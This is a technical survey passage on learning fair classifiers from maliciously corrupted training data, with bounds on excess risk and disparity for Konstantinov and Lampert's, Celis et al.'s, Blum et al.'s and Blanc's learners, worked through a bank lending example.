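No test of accuracy can reveal a wrong guess. g₃ and g₄ would each misclassify about 2.6% of a million verified applicants, and no classifier in the class does better. They refuse different people, but an accuracy test only counts mistakes. Measuring disparity on the training data doesn't help either, because the false records give both classifiers a measured disparity of 0.85. To tell them apart, an auditor needs to measure disparity on applicants whose recorded group she can trust.

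The damage is most striking when the minority is very small. In the earlier case with P0 = 0.02 and α = 0.05, the learner had to guess between a classifier that approves 98% of each group and one that approves nobody in the minority. Both classify 98% of applicants correctly.

When the adversary leaves accuracy alone, the proof gives an excess disparity of α/(2·P0·P1·(1 − α)), slightly more than the bound above. The adversary achieves the same excess disparity when it damages accuracy too.

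### The same limits for equal opportunity

For equal opportunity, the bounds depend on P10, which is again the share of the population that belongs to group 0 and would repay. P11 is the corresponding share for group 1. Konstantinov and Lampert use group 0 for the group with the smaller share, so it may still be the larger group overall if few of its members would repay.

When the adversary damages both objectives, the excess risk and excess disparity are at least

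min{ α/(1 − α), 2·P10, 2·(1 − P10 − P11) }

and

min{ α/(2·(1 − α)·P10), 1, (1 − P10 − P11)/P10 }.

The additional terms matter only when would-be repayers in group 0, or defaulters in the whole population, are rare compared with the false examples. With the bank's original figures, P10 = 0.08 and P11 = 0.48, the additional terms change nothing at α = 0.05, and the excess disparity stays at 0.33. Under demographic parity, the excess disparity from the same corruption is 0.16, because the smaller group has more members than would-be repayers.

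When the adversary leaves accuracy at its best, the bound on excess disparity is

min{ α/(2·(1 − α)·P10), 1 } · (1 − P10/P11).

For the bank, this is 0.27. Of the 3,800 clean applicants, 304 in group 0 and 1,824 in group 1 would repay. One classifier wrongly refuses 100 of the 304, which gives a disparity of 0.33, and the other wrongly refuses 100 of the 1,824, which gives 0.05.

The last factor makes the bound zero when P10 = P11, since 100 refusals then cause the same disparity in either group. Konstantinov and Lampert believe that the factor comes from their method of proof, but they had no construction that avoids it. A small change provides one. Let both classifiers also wrongly refuse another 17 would-be repayers in group 0. If the other 100 refusals fall on group 1, each group loses about 5.5% of its would-be repayers, and the disparity is practically zero. If they fall on group 0,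 that group loses 38% and group 1 loses nobody. The risks are still equal, and the excess disparity rises from 0.27 to 0.38. In general, for small α, it becomes

α/(2·(1 − α)) · (1/P10 + 1/P11),

which doesn't vanish when the groups have equally many would-be repayers.

### Minimising the weighted objective anyway

A learner that has to cope with an adversary might be expected to look for suspicious records. The first learner that Konstantinov and Lampert analyse doesn't. It is the learner from the clean-data guarantee, which minimises R̂(h) + λD̂(h) on the sample. They prove that for any class of finite VC dimension, any distribution and any malicious adversary of power α, its weighted objective exceeds the best in the class by at most

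3α + 2λΔ + sampling error, where Δ = 2α/(P0/3 + α),

with probability at least 1 − δ once the sample is large enough. For equal opportunity, P10 replaces P0. The sampling error goes to zero as the sample grows, and the rest stays.

The adversary almost certainly controls at most 1.5αn of the n examples, which is 1.5 times the expected number. These examples can shift any classifier's empirical risk by at most 1.5α. As with clean data, the error can count twice, because it can make the learner's choice look better than it is and the best classifier look worse, so the total is at most 3α.

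If a group's records consist of C genuine and B false examples, the false ones can move its measured approval rate by at most B/(B + C). To bound the error in the disparity, the proof assumes that the smaller group has at least half as many genuine examples as expected, treats the larger group as if it were just as small, and lets the adversary divide its false examples between the groups in the most harmful way. The errors in the two groups' rates then add up to at most Δ. The genuine examples behave like a clean sample, because the coin flip that marks an example doesn't depend on its contents, so the clean-data argument covers the rest.

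For small α, Δ is about 6α/P0, so the upper bound grows like α + λα/P0, as the lower bound does. The most obvious learner therefore achieves the best possible dependence on the amount of corruption and the size of the minority.

### What the constants are worth

The bounds match "up to constant factors", but the size of those factors determines whether the guarantee is useful to a bank. The table gives the excess weighted objective in the limit of infinite data, for demographic parity with P0 = 0.2 and λ = 1.

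| α | Unavoidable for some populations | Upper bound with exact counts | Published upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.062 |
| 0.01 | 0.042 | 0.116 | 0.552 |
| 0.05 | 0.217 | 0.517 | 1.864 |

At α = 0.05, the published bound is so loose that a learner could return the worst classifier in the class and still satisfy it. If the smaller group is a fifth of the population, two classifiers whose disparities differ by x must make the same prediction for at least a share 0.2x of all people. Their risks then differ by at most 1 − 0.2x, and their weighted objectives by at most 1 + 0.8x, which is never more than 1.8, a gap the bound permits.

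At α = 0.001 the upper bound is informative but 15 times the lower bound. For very small α, the risk parts of the two bounds differ by a factor of 3 and the disparity parts by a factor of 24·P1, which is 19 here and approaches 24 as the minority group shrinks.

Much of this is slack in the proof. It allows for 1.5 times as many false examples as expected and for half as many genuine ones from the smaller group, and a final simplification costs almost another factor of 2. In a very large sample, the counts are close to their expected values. The adversary then does most damage in these examples by placing all its records in the smaller group, which gives

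2α + 2λα/(α + (1 − α)·P0).

This is the middle column, and it stays within a factor of 3 of the lower bound.

Suppose the bank wants to guarantee a weighted objective within 0.05 of the best. It can tolerate about one false record in 1,250 by the published bound, or one in 240 with exact counts. If more than one record in 83 is false, no learner could give this guarantee for every class.

For accuracy alone, researchers know the exact constant. As Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, recalls, plain empirical risk minimisation attains the limit of about α/(1 − α) for deterministic rules when the class contains a perfect classifier. (Randomised rules can halve it.)

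Sampling error is also an obstacle. For a class of VC dimension 1, with P0 = 0.2, λ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the published sampling-error terms still add up to about 0.06 with 100 million examples. Konstantinov and Lampert say they did not aim for optimal sample sizes.

### Bounding risk and disparity separately

A bound on a weighted sum doesn't say how the loss divides between risk and disparity. Konstantinov and Lampert therefore study a second learner, for classes in which one classifier h* has both the lowest risk and the lowest disparity. The front is then a single point, and the learner can aim for it in both respects:

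1. It lists the classifiers whose empirical risk is within 3α of the lowest in the class.
2. It lists those whose sample disparity is within 2Δ of the lowest.
3. It returns any classifier that is on both lists. If there is none, it returns any classifier at all.

Both limits include an allowance for sampling error. With high probability h* is on both lists, because the corruption can't push its measured risk or disparity past these limits. Any other classifier on both lists exceeds h* by at most 6α in true risk and at most 4Δ in true disparity, plus sampling error in each. The same holds for equal opportunity with P10 in place of P0.

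This learner must know α and P0. Konstantinov and Lampert suggest having a trusted authority verify a small random sample of the data, or running another survey. If 10 of 1,000 verified records are false, α is about 0.01, give or take 0.003.

The weighted learner can match the second learner's guarantee. If its weighted objective is at most 3α + 2λΔ above the best, then its excess risk is at most that amount and its excess disparity is at most that amount divided by λ, because no hypothesis has lower risk or lower disparity than h*. With λ = 3α/(2Δ), these bounds become 6α and 4Δ, the same as the second learner's. This λ equals (P0 + 3α)/4, which is about a quarter of the minority share when corruption is rare, so the bank hardly needs to know α to choose it.

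The weighted learner also does better when no classifier has both the lowest risk and the lowest disparity. Among the bank's original five classifiers, h₁ has the lowest risk and h₅ the lowest disparity. At α = 0.001 and with plenty of data, the first list contains only h₁, which has a disparity of 0.30 and isn't on the second list. Because the lists don't overlap, the learner that uses them may return any classifier, including h₃, which h₂ dominates. The weighted learner would still come close to the best value for its λ.

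A single classifier could plausibly be best in both accuracy and fairness when fairness means equal opportunity, because a perfect predictor satisfies it. This is less likely under demographic parity, because groups often differ in their base rates. Konstantinov and Lampert expect their analysis to extend to a classifier that is nearly best in both respects, but leave this to future work.

### When the class contains a perfect classifier

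A learner can reach bounds of the same order with fewer examples if the class is finite and some classifier in it makes no mistakes on clean data (the realizable case). The learners above need on the order of 1/α² examples before their sampling error is as small as the damage from corruption. Konstantinov and Lampert give a learner for equal opportunity that needs only on the order of 1/α.

The saving is possible because rare events are easier to count precisely. The standard error of a measured rate p is √(p(1 − p)/n). If p is near 1/2, reducing this error to α takes about 1/(4α²) examples. If p is itself about α, it takes only about 1/α. A perfect classifier has an error rate of zero on the genuine examples, and it refuses none of the genuine would-be repayers. The learner therefore keeps the classifiers that

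- have an empirical risk of at most 1.5α, and
- refuse at most a share Δ of the recorded repayers in each group, with P10 in place of P0 in Δ.

It returns any of these. The choice to count refusals instead of approvals matters to the proof, because only the refusals are rare.

With 1,000 classifiers, P10 = 0.08 and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires about 423,000 examples at α = 0.001 to guarantee a risk of at most 6α and a disparity of at most 4Δ. At α = 0.0001, it requires about 4.2 million, a tenfold increase where the earlier rate would require a hundredfold one.

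At α = 0.001, though, 4Δ is 0.29, a weak promise when a perfectly fair classifier exists. In this setting a learner that ignores fairness has a better guarantee. If the labels are those of a perfect classifier, every would-be repayer whom h refuses is a mistake, so the refused repayers of group 0 make up at most a share R(h) of the population. Group 0 therefore loses at most a share R(h)/P10 of its would-be repayers. Group 1 has at least as many, so it loses no more than that either, and

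D(h) ≤ R(h)/P10.

Empirical risk minimisation reaches a risk of α/(1 − α) in the limit of infinite data, so its disparity is at most α/((1 − α)·P10). For the bank at α = 0.001, this bound is 0.0125, only twice the lower bound. Minimising error therefore also makes the classifier nearly fair here, but this stops being true as soon as every classifier in the class makes some mistakes, as the populations T₃ and T₄ show.

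### Adversaries that change only labels or groups

Konstantinov and Lampert see their results as a reason to study weaker forms of corruption, under which fair learning may still be possible. They cite earlier work that recovers fair classifiers when only the labels or only the recorded groups are wrong, given further assumptions about the errors.

Such a restriction helps much less if the adversary may choose which examples to corrupt. Suppose it can change only the recorded group. When the examples are selected at random, T₃ and T₄ are easy to tell apart, because about 95% of applicants with profile x₃ still have the correct group recorded. But an adversary that chooses the examples can concentrate on x₃ and x₄. If each profile makes up 5% of the population, changing the group in half of their records hides the difference between T₃ and T₄, as in the earlier example of nasty noise. The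 wrong classifier's excess disparity is again 0.31, almost twice the 0.16 that the malicious adversary causes with full control over randomly selected examples.

Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2021) study this adversary in *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations*. Their motivation includes people who deliberately misreport their group and software that makes related mistakes when it fills in missing groups. They measure fairness as the ratio of the lower approval rate to the higher, as the 80% rule does, and look for the most accurate classifier with a ratio of at least τ. They assume that the people the best such classifier approves in each group make up at least a known share q of the whole population.

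Their learner minimises the empirical risk under two constraints. The ratio on the sample must be no lower than a threshold slightly below τ, and the approved members of each group must make up at least about q − α of the sample. The second constraint excludes classifiers whose ratio could change greatly because of a few false records. If a classifier approves only five people in a group, five false records can double or halve that group's apparent approval rate. With α below q/2 and enough data, the risk is at most about 2α above the best, and the ratio falls short of τ by at most about 8ατ/(q − 2α).

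If the target is a classifier like the bank's h₂, which approves 60 people from group 0 out of every 1,000 applicants, then q is 0.06. The ratio of h₂ is 0.6, and at α = 0.001 the learner can guarantee a ratio of about 0.52.

Celis and colleagues also prove that a learner can't do much better:

- Without a lower limit on q, even the smallest amount of corruption is too much. At τ = 0.8, no learner can guarantee both an excess risk below 1/2 and a ratio above 0.5.
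- With such a limit, a learner whose ratio falls short by much less than α/(10q) must accept an excess risk of nearly 1/4.
- No learner can guarantee an excess risk below α.

These results hold for every sufficiently rich class, including common ones such as decision trees, whereas Konstantinov and Lampert construct a special class of two classifiers. A class counts as rich here only if its classifiers can treat people with the same features differently according to their group. The bank's classifiers can't do this, so false group records don't affect their empirical risk and damage only their fairness.

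In experiments with linear classifiers on the COMPAS and Adult data, Celis and colleagues corrupted the group records and compared their method with several others, including the learner of Konstantinov and Lampert. Their method's trade-off between fairness and accuracy was similar to or better than the others' in various settings, and none of the others dominated it. They used a standard solver that may not find the optimum, so the theoretical guarantee doesn't strictly cover the classifiers they tested.

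False labels affect the two fairness notions differently. Demographic parity doesn't use labels, so the measured disparity stays correct and only accuracy falls. Blanc gives the exact loss when the adversary chooses which labels to change: the best deterministic rule has a risk of 2α, and a randomised one can achieve α. Under equal opportunity, a false label also changes who counts as a would-be repayer. The bank's h₂ approves 50 of the 80 would-be repayers in group 0. If an adversary changes 10 labels in 1,000, so that 10 refused defaulters appear to have repaid, the measured approval rate falls from 62.5% to 56% (50 of 90), and the measured disparity rises from 0.125 to 0.19.

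### Adversaries that choose the examples

Under nasty noise, the adversary may choose which examples to corrupt and change everything about them. Konstantinov and Lampert note that their lower bounds still apply because this adversary is stronger, but they leave open whether it can do more damage. Their upper bounds don't carry over directly, because the proof relies on the unmarked examples being a representative sample of the population. They no longer are if the adversary has, for example, removed every approved member of group 0.

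They mention Celis and colleagues' work as the only earlier work on fairness with an adversary of this kind. They describe it as limited to false group records, but it also extends its guarantee to full nasty noise. If an adversary alters a share α of the sample, the sample average of any quantity between 0 and 1 changes by at most α, whichever examples the adversary picks. The extension uses this bound to compare the corrupted sample with the original clean one instead of with the unmarked examples, which avoids the difficulty.

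The same comparison answers the open question for disparity measured as a difference. With a large sample, altering a share α of the examples moves the approval rate of group 0 by at most α/P0 and that of group 1 by at most α/P1. The measured disparity is therefore wrong by at most the sum of these, α/(P0·P1). Since errors can count twice, the learner that minimises the empirical weighted objective comes within

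2α + 2λα/(P0·P1)

of the best. In the nasty version of the two-classifier construction, the wrong classifier is worse by 2α in risk and by α/(P0·P1) in disparity, so the two bounds differ by less than a factor of 2. Nasty noise is more damaging than malicious noise, but it doesn't change the dependence on α and P0. With P0 = 0.2, λ = 1 and α = 0.05, the upper bound is 0.73, less than half of the 1.86 that the published theorem gives for the weaker adversary.

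Blanc and colleagues' comparison of nasty and malicious noise contributes less to this question than its title suggests, because it mainly concerns running time, which Konstantinov and Lampert don't restrict. Blanc and colleagues show that when learners must work for every distribution, a fast learner with risk r under malicious noise can be turned into a fast learner with risk of about r·(1 − α) + α under nasty noise. They also note that, with no limit on running time, searching the whole class was already well known to give a risk of order α under both kinds of noise.

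Their result also covers only accuracy. In the realizable case under equal opportunity, it limits disparity too, because D(h) ≤ R(h)/P10. A risk of α/(1 − α) under malicious noise rises to about 2α under nasty noise, so the disparity under nasty noise is at most about 2α/P10. In other cases, a bound on risk does little to limit disparity, since two classifiers with the same risk can treat the groups very differently.

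### A small trusted dataset

All these lower bounds assume that the learner has a single dataset of unknown quality. Konstantinov and Lampert propose using a small verified dataset both to train a classifier and to check its fairness before anyone relies on it. For one finished classifier, about 880 people from each group are enough to measure both groups' approval rates to within 0.05 with probability 0.95. To check demographic parity, the auditor has to verify only these people's features and group.

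In T₃, such a check would show that g₄ approves everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0, but not that this disparity is avoidable, because g₃ also has a large disparity. To find out whether it is avoidable, the auditor also has to evaluate the alternatives on the verified data, which takes more data when the class is large.

The bank can use the corrupted data to rule out some classifiers. When α = 0.001, P0 = 0.2 and λ = 1, with enough corrupted data, the best classifier's measured objective is at most 0.012 above the lowest in the class, by the exact counts in the table. The bank can discard every classifier above that margin and use the verified data to choose among the rest. By the clean-data formula, choosing among ten classifiers takes 38% of the examples needed to choose among a million. At α = 0.05, the margin is 0.52, and the bank may not be able to discard any classifiers.

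## Classifiers that are allowed to randomise

With the two-classifier class, a learner that must return one of the two classifiers can be forced to guess. Blum and colleagues let the learner return a rule from outside the class that sometimes decides at random. Under demographic parity, such a learner loses accuracy only in proportion to α, which is the best possible even without a fairness requirement. Under other fairness notions, it can lose much more. Their theorems require the rule to be fair only on the corrupted data, so they don't guarantee that it lies on the Pareto front of the clean population.

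### Adding noise to a classifier

The randomised expansion of a class contains a randomised classifier h_{p,q} for every classifier h in the class and every pair of probabilities p and q. For each applicant, h_{p,q} follows h with probability 1 − p, and otherwise approves the applicant with probability q. When p = 1 and q = 1, it approves everyone, so the expanded class always contains a perfectly fair classifier. The open question is how much requiring fairness reduces accuracy.

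The learner may choose a different h, p and q for each group. Suppose h satisfies demographic parity on clean data and approves a share r of some group, but the false records change this share to s in the corrupted data. Noise can change it back:

- If s is below r, set q = 1 and p = (r − s)/(1 − s). The noise approves a share p of the people h refuses, and the group's rate becomes s + p(1 − s) = r.
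- If s is above r, set q = 0 and p = (s − r)/s. The noise refuses a share p of the people h approves, and the rate becomes (1 − p)s = r.

After this correction, both groups have their clean rates again, and these were equal, so the rule looks perfectly fair on the corrupted data.

Suppose a bank has 3,800 genuine applicants, 760 in group 0 and 3,040 in group 1. Half of each group would repay, and h approves exactly those people. An adversary with α = 0.05 adds 200 false records, each describing a group 0 member who repaid and whom h approves.

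| | Group 0 approved | Group 1 approved |
|---|---|---|
| h, genuine applicants | 380 of 760 (50%) | 1,520 of 3,040 (50%) |
| h, corrupted sample | 580 of 960 (60.4%) | 1,520 of 3,040 (50%) |
| h with noise, corrupted sample | 480 of 960 (50%) | 1,520 of 3,040 (50%) |
| h with noise, genuine applicants | 314 of 760 (41.4%) | 1,520 of 3,040 (50%) |

Group 0's rate has gone up, so q = 0 and p = 0.104/0.604 = 0.172. The noisy rule refuses 17.2% of the group 0 members whom h would approve. About 66 of them are genuine, which raises the risk from 0 to 0.017. The bank could instead raise group 1's rate to 60.4%, but it would then approve about 317 people who would default.

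The loss of accuracy stays small even when one group is very small. If a group makes up a share P of the population, false records can move its approval rate by at most α/((1 − α)P + α), so a small group's rate is easy to distort. But the classifier only has to randomise that share of the group's predictions, which is at most α/(1 − α) of the whole population for any P. The same bound is enough for two groups together, because the adversary has to divide its false records between them. Blum and colleagues get 2α/(1 − α) because they add the bound over both groups, as if the adversary could use all its false records in each.

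The learner can't calculate p this way, because it doesn't know the clean rates. Instead, it considers the rules in the expanded class that look perfectly fair on the corrupted data and picks the one that makes the fewest mistakes on that data. The corrected version of the best fair classifier is one of these candidates. False records can make another candidate look better than it is, which adds at most a further α/(1 − α) to the risk. The learner's risk is therefore at most 2α/(1 − α) above that of the best fair classifier, or 0.105 at α = 0.05.

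### How the loss depends on the fairness notion

The table gives the worst-case loss of accuracy for five notions, with enough data and a suitable population.

| Notion | Loss grows like | At α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | α | at most 0.02 |
| Calibration, if the learner may change the bins | α | about 0.01 |
| Equal opportunity | √α | at least 0.05 |
| Equalized odds | constant | about 0.5 |
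| Predictive parity | constant | about 0.5 |

Equal opportunity loses more accuracy than demographic parity because it counts only would-be repayers, while the noise affects repayers and defaulters alike. If the learner has to raise a group's approval rate among repayers from 95% to 100%, the formula gives p = 0.05/0.05 = 1, so the bank would have to approve everyone in the group. Lowering the rate from 100% to 95% requires only p = 0.05.

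Blum and colleagues use these percentages in their own example, in which an adversary raises one group's rate from 95% to 100% by corrupting a few records. The learner can try to bring that rate back to 95%, which they compare to finding a needle in a haystack, or raise the other groups to 100%, which they suggest might be easier. Their formulas imply the opposite, since raising a rate to 100% loses more accuracy. The needle-in-a-haystack problem arises when the adversary has lowered a rate by hiding a few false repayers among many defaulters, because the learner can't use noise to approve the false repayers without also approving the defaulters.

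Their proof of the lower bound uses exactly this attack, on a minority whose share of the population is √α. With α = 0.01 and 10,000 records, the minority has 990 genuine members and the majority 8,910, and half of each would repay. A perfect classifier is available. The adversary inserts 100 minority members who look like defaulters but are recorded as having repaid. The perfect classifier now seems to approve only 495 of the minority's 595 repayers, or 83%, compared with 100% in the majority. The learner has two ways to equalise the rates:

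- It can approve the minority members who look like defaulters. This causes 495 mistakes, 5% of all genuine applicants.
- It can refuse 17% of the majority's repayers. This causes about 749 mistakes, or 7.6%.

Combining the two causes an intermediate loss of accuracy. No rule avoids this loss, even one outside the class. For small α the loss is at least √α/2, so one false record in 10,000 can reduce accuracy by 0.5 percentage points, 50 times the fraction of records corrupted.

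The loss can't grow faster than √α. If the minority's share P is below √α, the learner can adjust the minority's decisions to match the majority's apparent rate, which adds at most P to the loss. If P is larger, false records can open a gap of only about α/P between the two rates. The learner can close it by lowering the higher rate or raising the lower one, and at least one of these takes little noise, so the loss is of order α/P. The two bounds are equal at P = √α.

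This argument fails if would-be repayers are very rare in one group. The assumptions listed in the version that Blum and colleagues published at a 2024 conference don't exclude this case, but a revised version requires repayers to make up at least a fixed fraction of each group, such as 5%. The requirement is necessary. Suppose the two groups have 4,950 genuine members each, and half of group 1 would repay but only 100 people in group 0 would. With 100 false repayers hidden among group 0's defaulters, its apparent rate falls to 50%. Matching that rate with the least loss of accuracy means refusing half of group 1's repayers, or 12.5% of all applicants. The loss stays at about 12.5% for smaller α if group 0's repayers become rarer in proportion.

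Equalized odds also requires equal approval rates among people who would default, so corrupting the data on a small minority can make a classifier much less accurate on the majority. The adversary can add a copy of every minority record with the opposite label. Recorded repayers and defaulters in the minority then have identical features, so every classifier approves both at the same rate t. To satisfy equalized odds, the classifier must also approve the majority's repayers and defaulters at rate t. If half of the majority would repay, the classifier is wrong about half of the majority for any t, which is no better than a coin toss, even when the minority is only 1% of the population.

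The same attack works against predictive parity. Half of the approved minority members now seem to repay, so half of the approved majority members must repay too. If the classifier approves k repayers in the majority, it must also approve k defaulters. Its mistakes are those k defaulters plus the repayers it refuses, so their total always equals the number of repayers, which is half of the group. Blum and colleagues require the classifier to approve at least one person in each group. Without that condition, the bank could refuse the whole minority and treat the majority correctly, with an error of at most 1%.

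Calibration is much more robust because the learner can adjust each group's scores separately. Among people with a score of 0.6, 60% must repay in each group, but the groups may receive different scores. Suppose 100 people in one group have a score of 0.6, and the adversary adds 25 false defaulters to that bin. Only 60 of the 125 now seem to repay, so the learner lowers the bin's score to 0.48 for this group alone. A score moves by at most the share of false records in its bin, so the average change over all applicants is of order α. If the bank approves only people with scores above 0.5, it now refuses all 100 and makes 20 more mistakes, which is fewer than the 25 false records.

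Blum and colleagues also define parity calibration, which additionally requires each score to be equally common in both groups, so one group's scores again constrain the other's. The adversary can use the copying attack to force a score of 0.5 on the whole minority. The whole majority must then also score 0.5, and the loss is constant.

### Perfect fairness on the wrong data

Blum and colleagues define a robust learner as one that must be perfectly fair on the corrupted distribution and accurate on the clean one. The definition doesn't limit disparity on the clean distribution. In the bank example, h was perfectly fair to genuine applicants. The noisy rule approves 41.4% of group 0 and 50% of group 1, a disparity of 0.086, and it also has a higher risk than h, so h dominates it. The learner moved away from the Pareto front because it corrected a disparity that didn't exist among genuine applicants.

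The hidden disparity can be larger. With α = 0.05 and P0 = 0.2, false records can move the smaller group's rate by up to 0.21, so a rule that looks perfectly fair can have a true disparity of that size. This maximum depends on α and P0 in the same way as the lower bound of Konstantinov and Lampert, who measure disparity on clean data. Randomising therefore limits the accuracy lost to a fairness requirement, but the people the requirement is meant to protect can still face this disparity.

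The two papers also make different assumptions about the learner. Konstantinov and Lampert's classifiers see only the features, while the randomised expansion treats the groups separately. Access to group membership defeats their first construction. In both of its populations, everyone with profile x₃ or x₄ repays if they are in group 0 and defaults if they are in group 1, so a rule that approves these profiles only in group 0 makes no mistakes. The adversary could still force a loss of order α, but would have to adapt, for example by making the labels of one profile ambiguous within a single group. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act may prevent a US lender from using group membership in this way.

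Blum and colleagues also assume that some classifier in the original class satisfies the fairness notion exactly on clean data. The first construction doesn't meet this condition under demographic parity, because even its better classifier is far from parity. Finally, Blum and colleagues work with the corrupted distribution itself, whereas a learner with a finite sample would need some slack.

### Did the earlier theorem prove a constant loss?

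Konstantinov and Lampert's lower bounds on the excess risk of proper learners never exceed α/(1 − α) under either demographic parity or equal opportunity, which is about 0.01 at α = 0.01. When one classifier is best in both accuracy and fairness, a proper learner can also stay within about 6α of its risk. Blum and colleagues incorrectly write that Konstantinov and Lampert proved a constant loss of accuracy for proper learners under both notions.

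The earlier paper's wording may have contributed to the confusion. Konstantinov and Lampert say that the adversary can keep the learner "a constant away from optimality" in both objectives. Here "constant" means that more data doesn't reduce the gap. A smaller α does reduce the gap in risk, but the disparity can stay large as α goes to zero if the minority shrinks with α.

Proper learners can suffer a constant loss under the stricter rule that their output must look perfectly fair on corrupted data. Suppose the bank's class contains only h and the classifier that approves everyone. If the false records make h's two approval rates differ even slightly, only the classifier that approves everyone still looks perfectly fair, and it misclassifies about half of the applicants. Adding noise to h reduces this loss from 0.50 to 0.017.

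Loosening the fairness requirement would also solve the problem. A proper learner that allowed an apparent disparity of 0.21 could return h itself, which is fairer and more accurate than the noisy version. However, it would also have to allow some classifiers that really are unfair.

### Halving the error

When accuracy is the only goal, randomising halves the lowest risk that a learner can guarantee. Blanc proved this in April 2026 for classes that contain a perfect classifier. The deterministic limit is α/(1 − α), and Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues had shown in 1999 that no randomised rule can guarantee a risk below half of it. They could approach half only with a sample larger than the number of possible feature profiles. With a more practical sample size, they reached 6/7 of the deterministic limit. Blanc's learner comes within ε of the optimum, α/(2(1 − α)), with a sample of order d/ε²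 for a class of VC dimension d.

A simple case shows where the factor of two comes from. The earlier discussion included a pair of populations in which either g₃ or g₄ is perfect, and the learner can't tell which. Instead of picking one for everybody, the bank can toss a fair coin for each applicant on whom they disagree. With P0 = 0.2 and α = 0.05, this rule has a risk of 0.026 and a disparity of 0.082 in both populations, half of what a wrong guess would cost. No rule that sees only the features can have a lower risk in both, because its two risks always add up to at least 0.053. (The randomised expansion doesn't contain this rule. It mixes each classifier with noise, but not with other classifiers.)

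Mixing members of the class isn't always enough to achieve the optimal guarantee. Blanc's counterexample, adapted here to lending, has ten profiles and ten classifiers, each of which approves exactly one profile. With α = 0.1, the sample contains all ten profiles equally often, and everyone in it has defaulted. In the true population, one profile never occurs and the other nine are equally common. The adversary hides which profile is missing by inserting false defaulters with that profile. The classifier that approves the missing profile is perfect, since it refuses everybody who actually applies. Any mixture gives at least one classifier a weight of 0.1 or less. If that is the perfect one, the others have a total weight of at least 0.9 and are each wrong about a ninth of the applicants, so the risk is at least 0.1, compared with the optimal guarantee of 0.056.

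Refusing everyone would make no mistakes in any of these populations, but the class doesn't contain this rule. A majority vote of three different members produces it, because no profile gets more than one vote to accept. Blanc's learner therefore mixes majority votes of up to seven members. Since it can't identify the false records, its rule must do well against every classifier that could be the perfect one. A minimax argument shows that such a rule exists. The algorithm finds one by repeatedly looking for the classifier against which its current rule does worst and moving the rule towards that classifier.

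The same learner has a risk of at most 1.5α + ε under nasty noise, compared with 2α for deterministic rules. No learner that must work for every distribution can do better. If the learner knows how the features are distributed, it can reach α + ε.

None of these theorems includes a parity requirement, but Blanc connects them to another fairness notion, multiaccuracy. If the class includes indicators of group membership, multiaccuracy requires the average score in each group to be close to the share of positive labels there. Against an adversary that changes only labels, a randomised rule is optimal if and only if its scores are multiaccurate. But if the labels are correct, a multiaccurate rule that uses its scores as approval probabilities approves each group at about its base rate, so it violates demographic parity whenever the base rates differ.

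The accuracy guarantee does limit disparity under equal opportunity when the class contains a perfect classifier, because D(h) ≤ R(h)/P10 also holds for randomised rules. With α = 0.001 and P10 = 0.08, the bound is 0.0125 for empirical risk minimisation and 0.0063 for Blanc's learner, ignoring sampling error.

### The objection to deciding by chance

The bank's noisy rule can approve one applicant and refuse another with the same recorded features, and it can give the same person two different answers. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) say in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* that this violates intuitive notions of fairness, and that randomised classifiers are also vulnerable to repeated attempts. If a group 0 member whom h approves may apply three times, the chance of three refusals is 0.5%. Reapplication would therefore undo most of the correction and favour people who know to try again.

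*Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) collects several objections to earlier methods that randomise decisions on clean data. These methods ignore information that the decision-maker already has. They choose whose decisions to randomise by chance, rather than choosing the most uncertain cases. They also level down, because they add errors to the better-treated group until the error rates match. The same happens in the bank example, where 66 people in group 0 lose loans and nobody in group 1 benefits.

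They propose instead collecting more information about the groups or individuals who are harder to classify. They tested this on four public datasets, including a survey of 70,305 Mexican households, and found that it could achieve parity with substantially lower error rates than randomising. A bank with corrupted training data could also use extra information, but it would still need trustworthy records to learn what that information means.

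Another response is to make the random choices once, before anyone applies. In *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta study how closely a fixed classifier can imitate a randomised one. They use a hash function to assign each feature profile a pseudo-random threshold, and the bank approves an applicant whose approval probability reaches it. The same profile then always gets the same answer. If no profile is common, the overall approval rates stay close to those of the randomised rule. Blanc similarly finds that a deterministic rule can replace a randomised one with comparable error when no single profile makes up much of the population. This doesn't work with only four profiles, as in the two-classifier construction, because one draw decides the outcome for everyone who shares a profile.

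Even when the draws are fixed, nearly identical people can be treated differently. Manning, Salim and Chan (2024) raise a similar objection to randomised scoring methods, which can give two similar people in the same group very different odds. Wu and colleagues prove that separate pseudo-random thresholds can treat similar people almost as differently as independent coin tosses would. Using a single random threshold for everyone avoids this but makes the overall result much less predictable. In the bank example, it would refuse all 380 creditworthy members of group 0 with probability 0.172 and approve them all otherwise. Wu and colleagues propose a compromise that uses a hash function to give similar people the same threshold in most cases. If the bank has a suitable measure of how similar two applicants are, this keeps the overall rates close to the intended ones with only a modest loss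 of similar treatment.

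## Treating similar individuals similarly

Fairness itself can also be defined using a measure of how similar two applicants are, as a condition on pairs of people instead of groups. Rothblum and Yona study learning under such a condition in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*. Their main negative result concerns computing time, which Konstantinov and Lampert do not limit. A learner can have enough information to find a point on the front and still be unable to find it in a reasonable time.

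### Perfect and approximate metric-fairness

Cynthia Dwork and four colleagues introduced the idea in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011). A similarity metric d assigns each pair of people a distance between 0 and 1, which expresses how different they are for the task at hand. A predictor h gives each applicant x a probability h(x) of a positive label, and its risk is the probability that a decision drawn in this way is wrong. The predictor is perfectly metric-fair if, for every pair of people,

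|h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′).

If two applicants are 0.1 apart, the bank may approve them with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.70, but not 0.80 and 0.65. A rule without randomness passes only if everyone it approves is at distance 1 from everyone it refuses, so the definition suits probabilistic predictors better. The metric might come from a regulator or from an existing measure such as a credit score.

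Metric-fairness can conflict with parity between groups. In an earlier example, the best rule for demographic parity at λ = 0.05 approved minority applicants whose chance of repaying was above 0.25 and majority applicants whose chance was above about 0.53. A minority applicant with a 40% chance is therefore approved while a majority applicant with the same chance is rejected, even though the distance between them is 0 if the metric is the difference in repayment chances. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) proves a general conflict of this kind for predictors that minimise squared error under demographic parity. Under two assumptions, one of which is that parity doesn't already hold, such a predictor violates the similarity condition, even if the condition is loosened so that predictions may differ by any fixed multiple of the distance.

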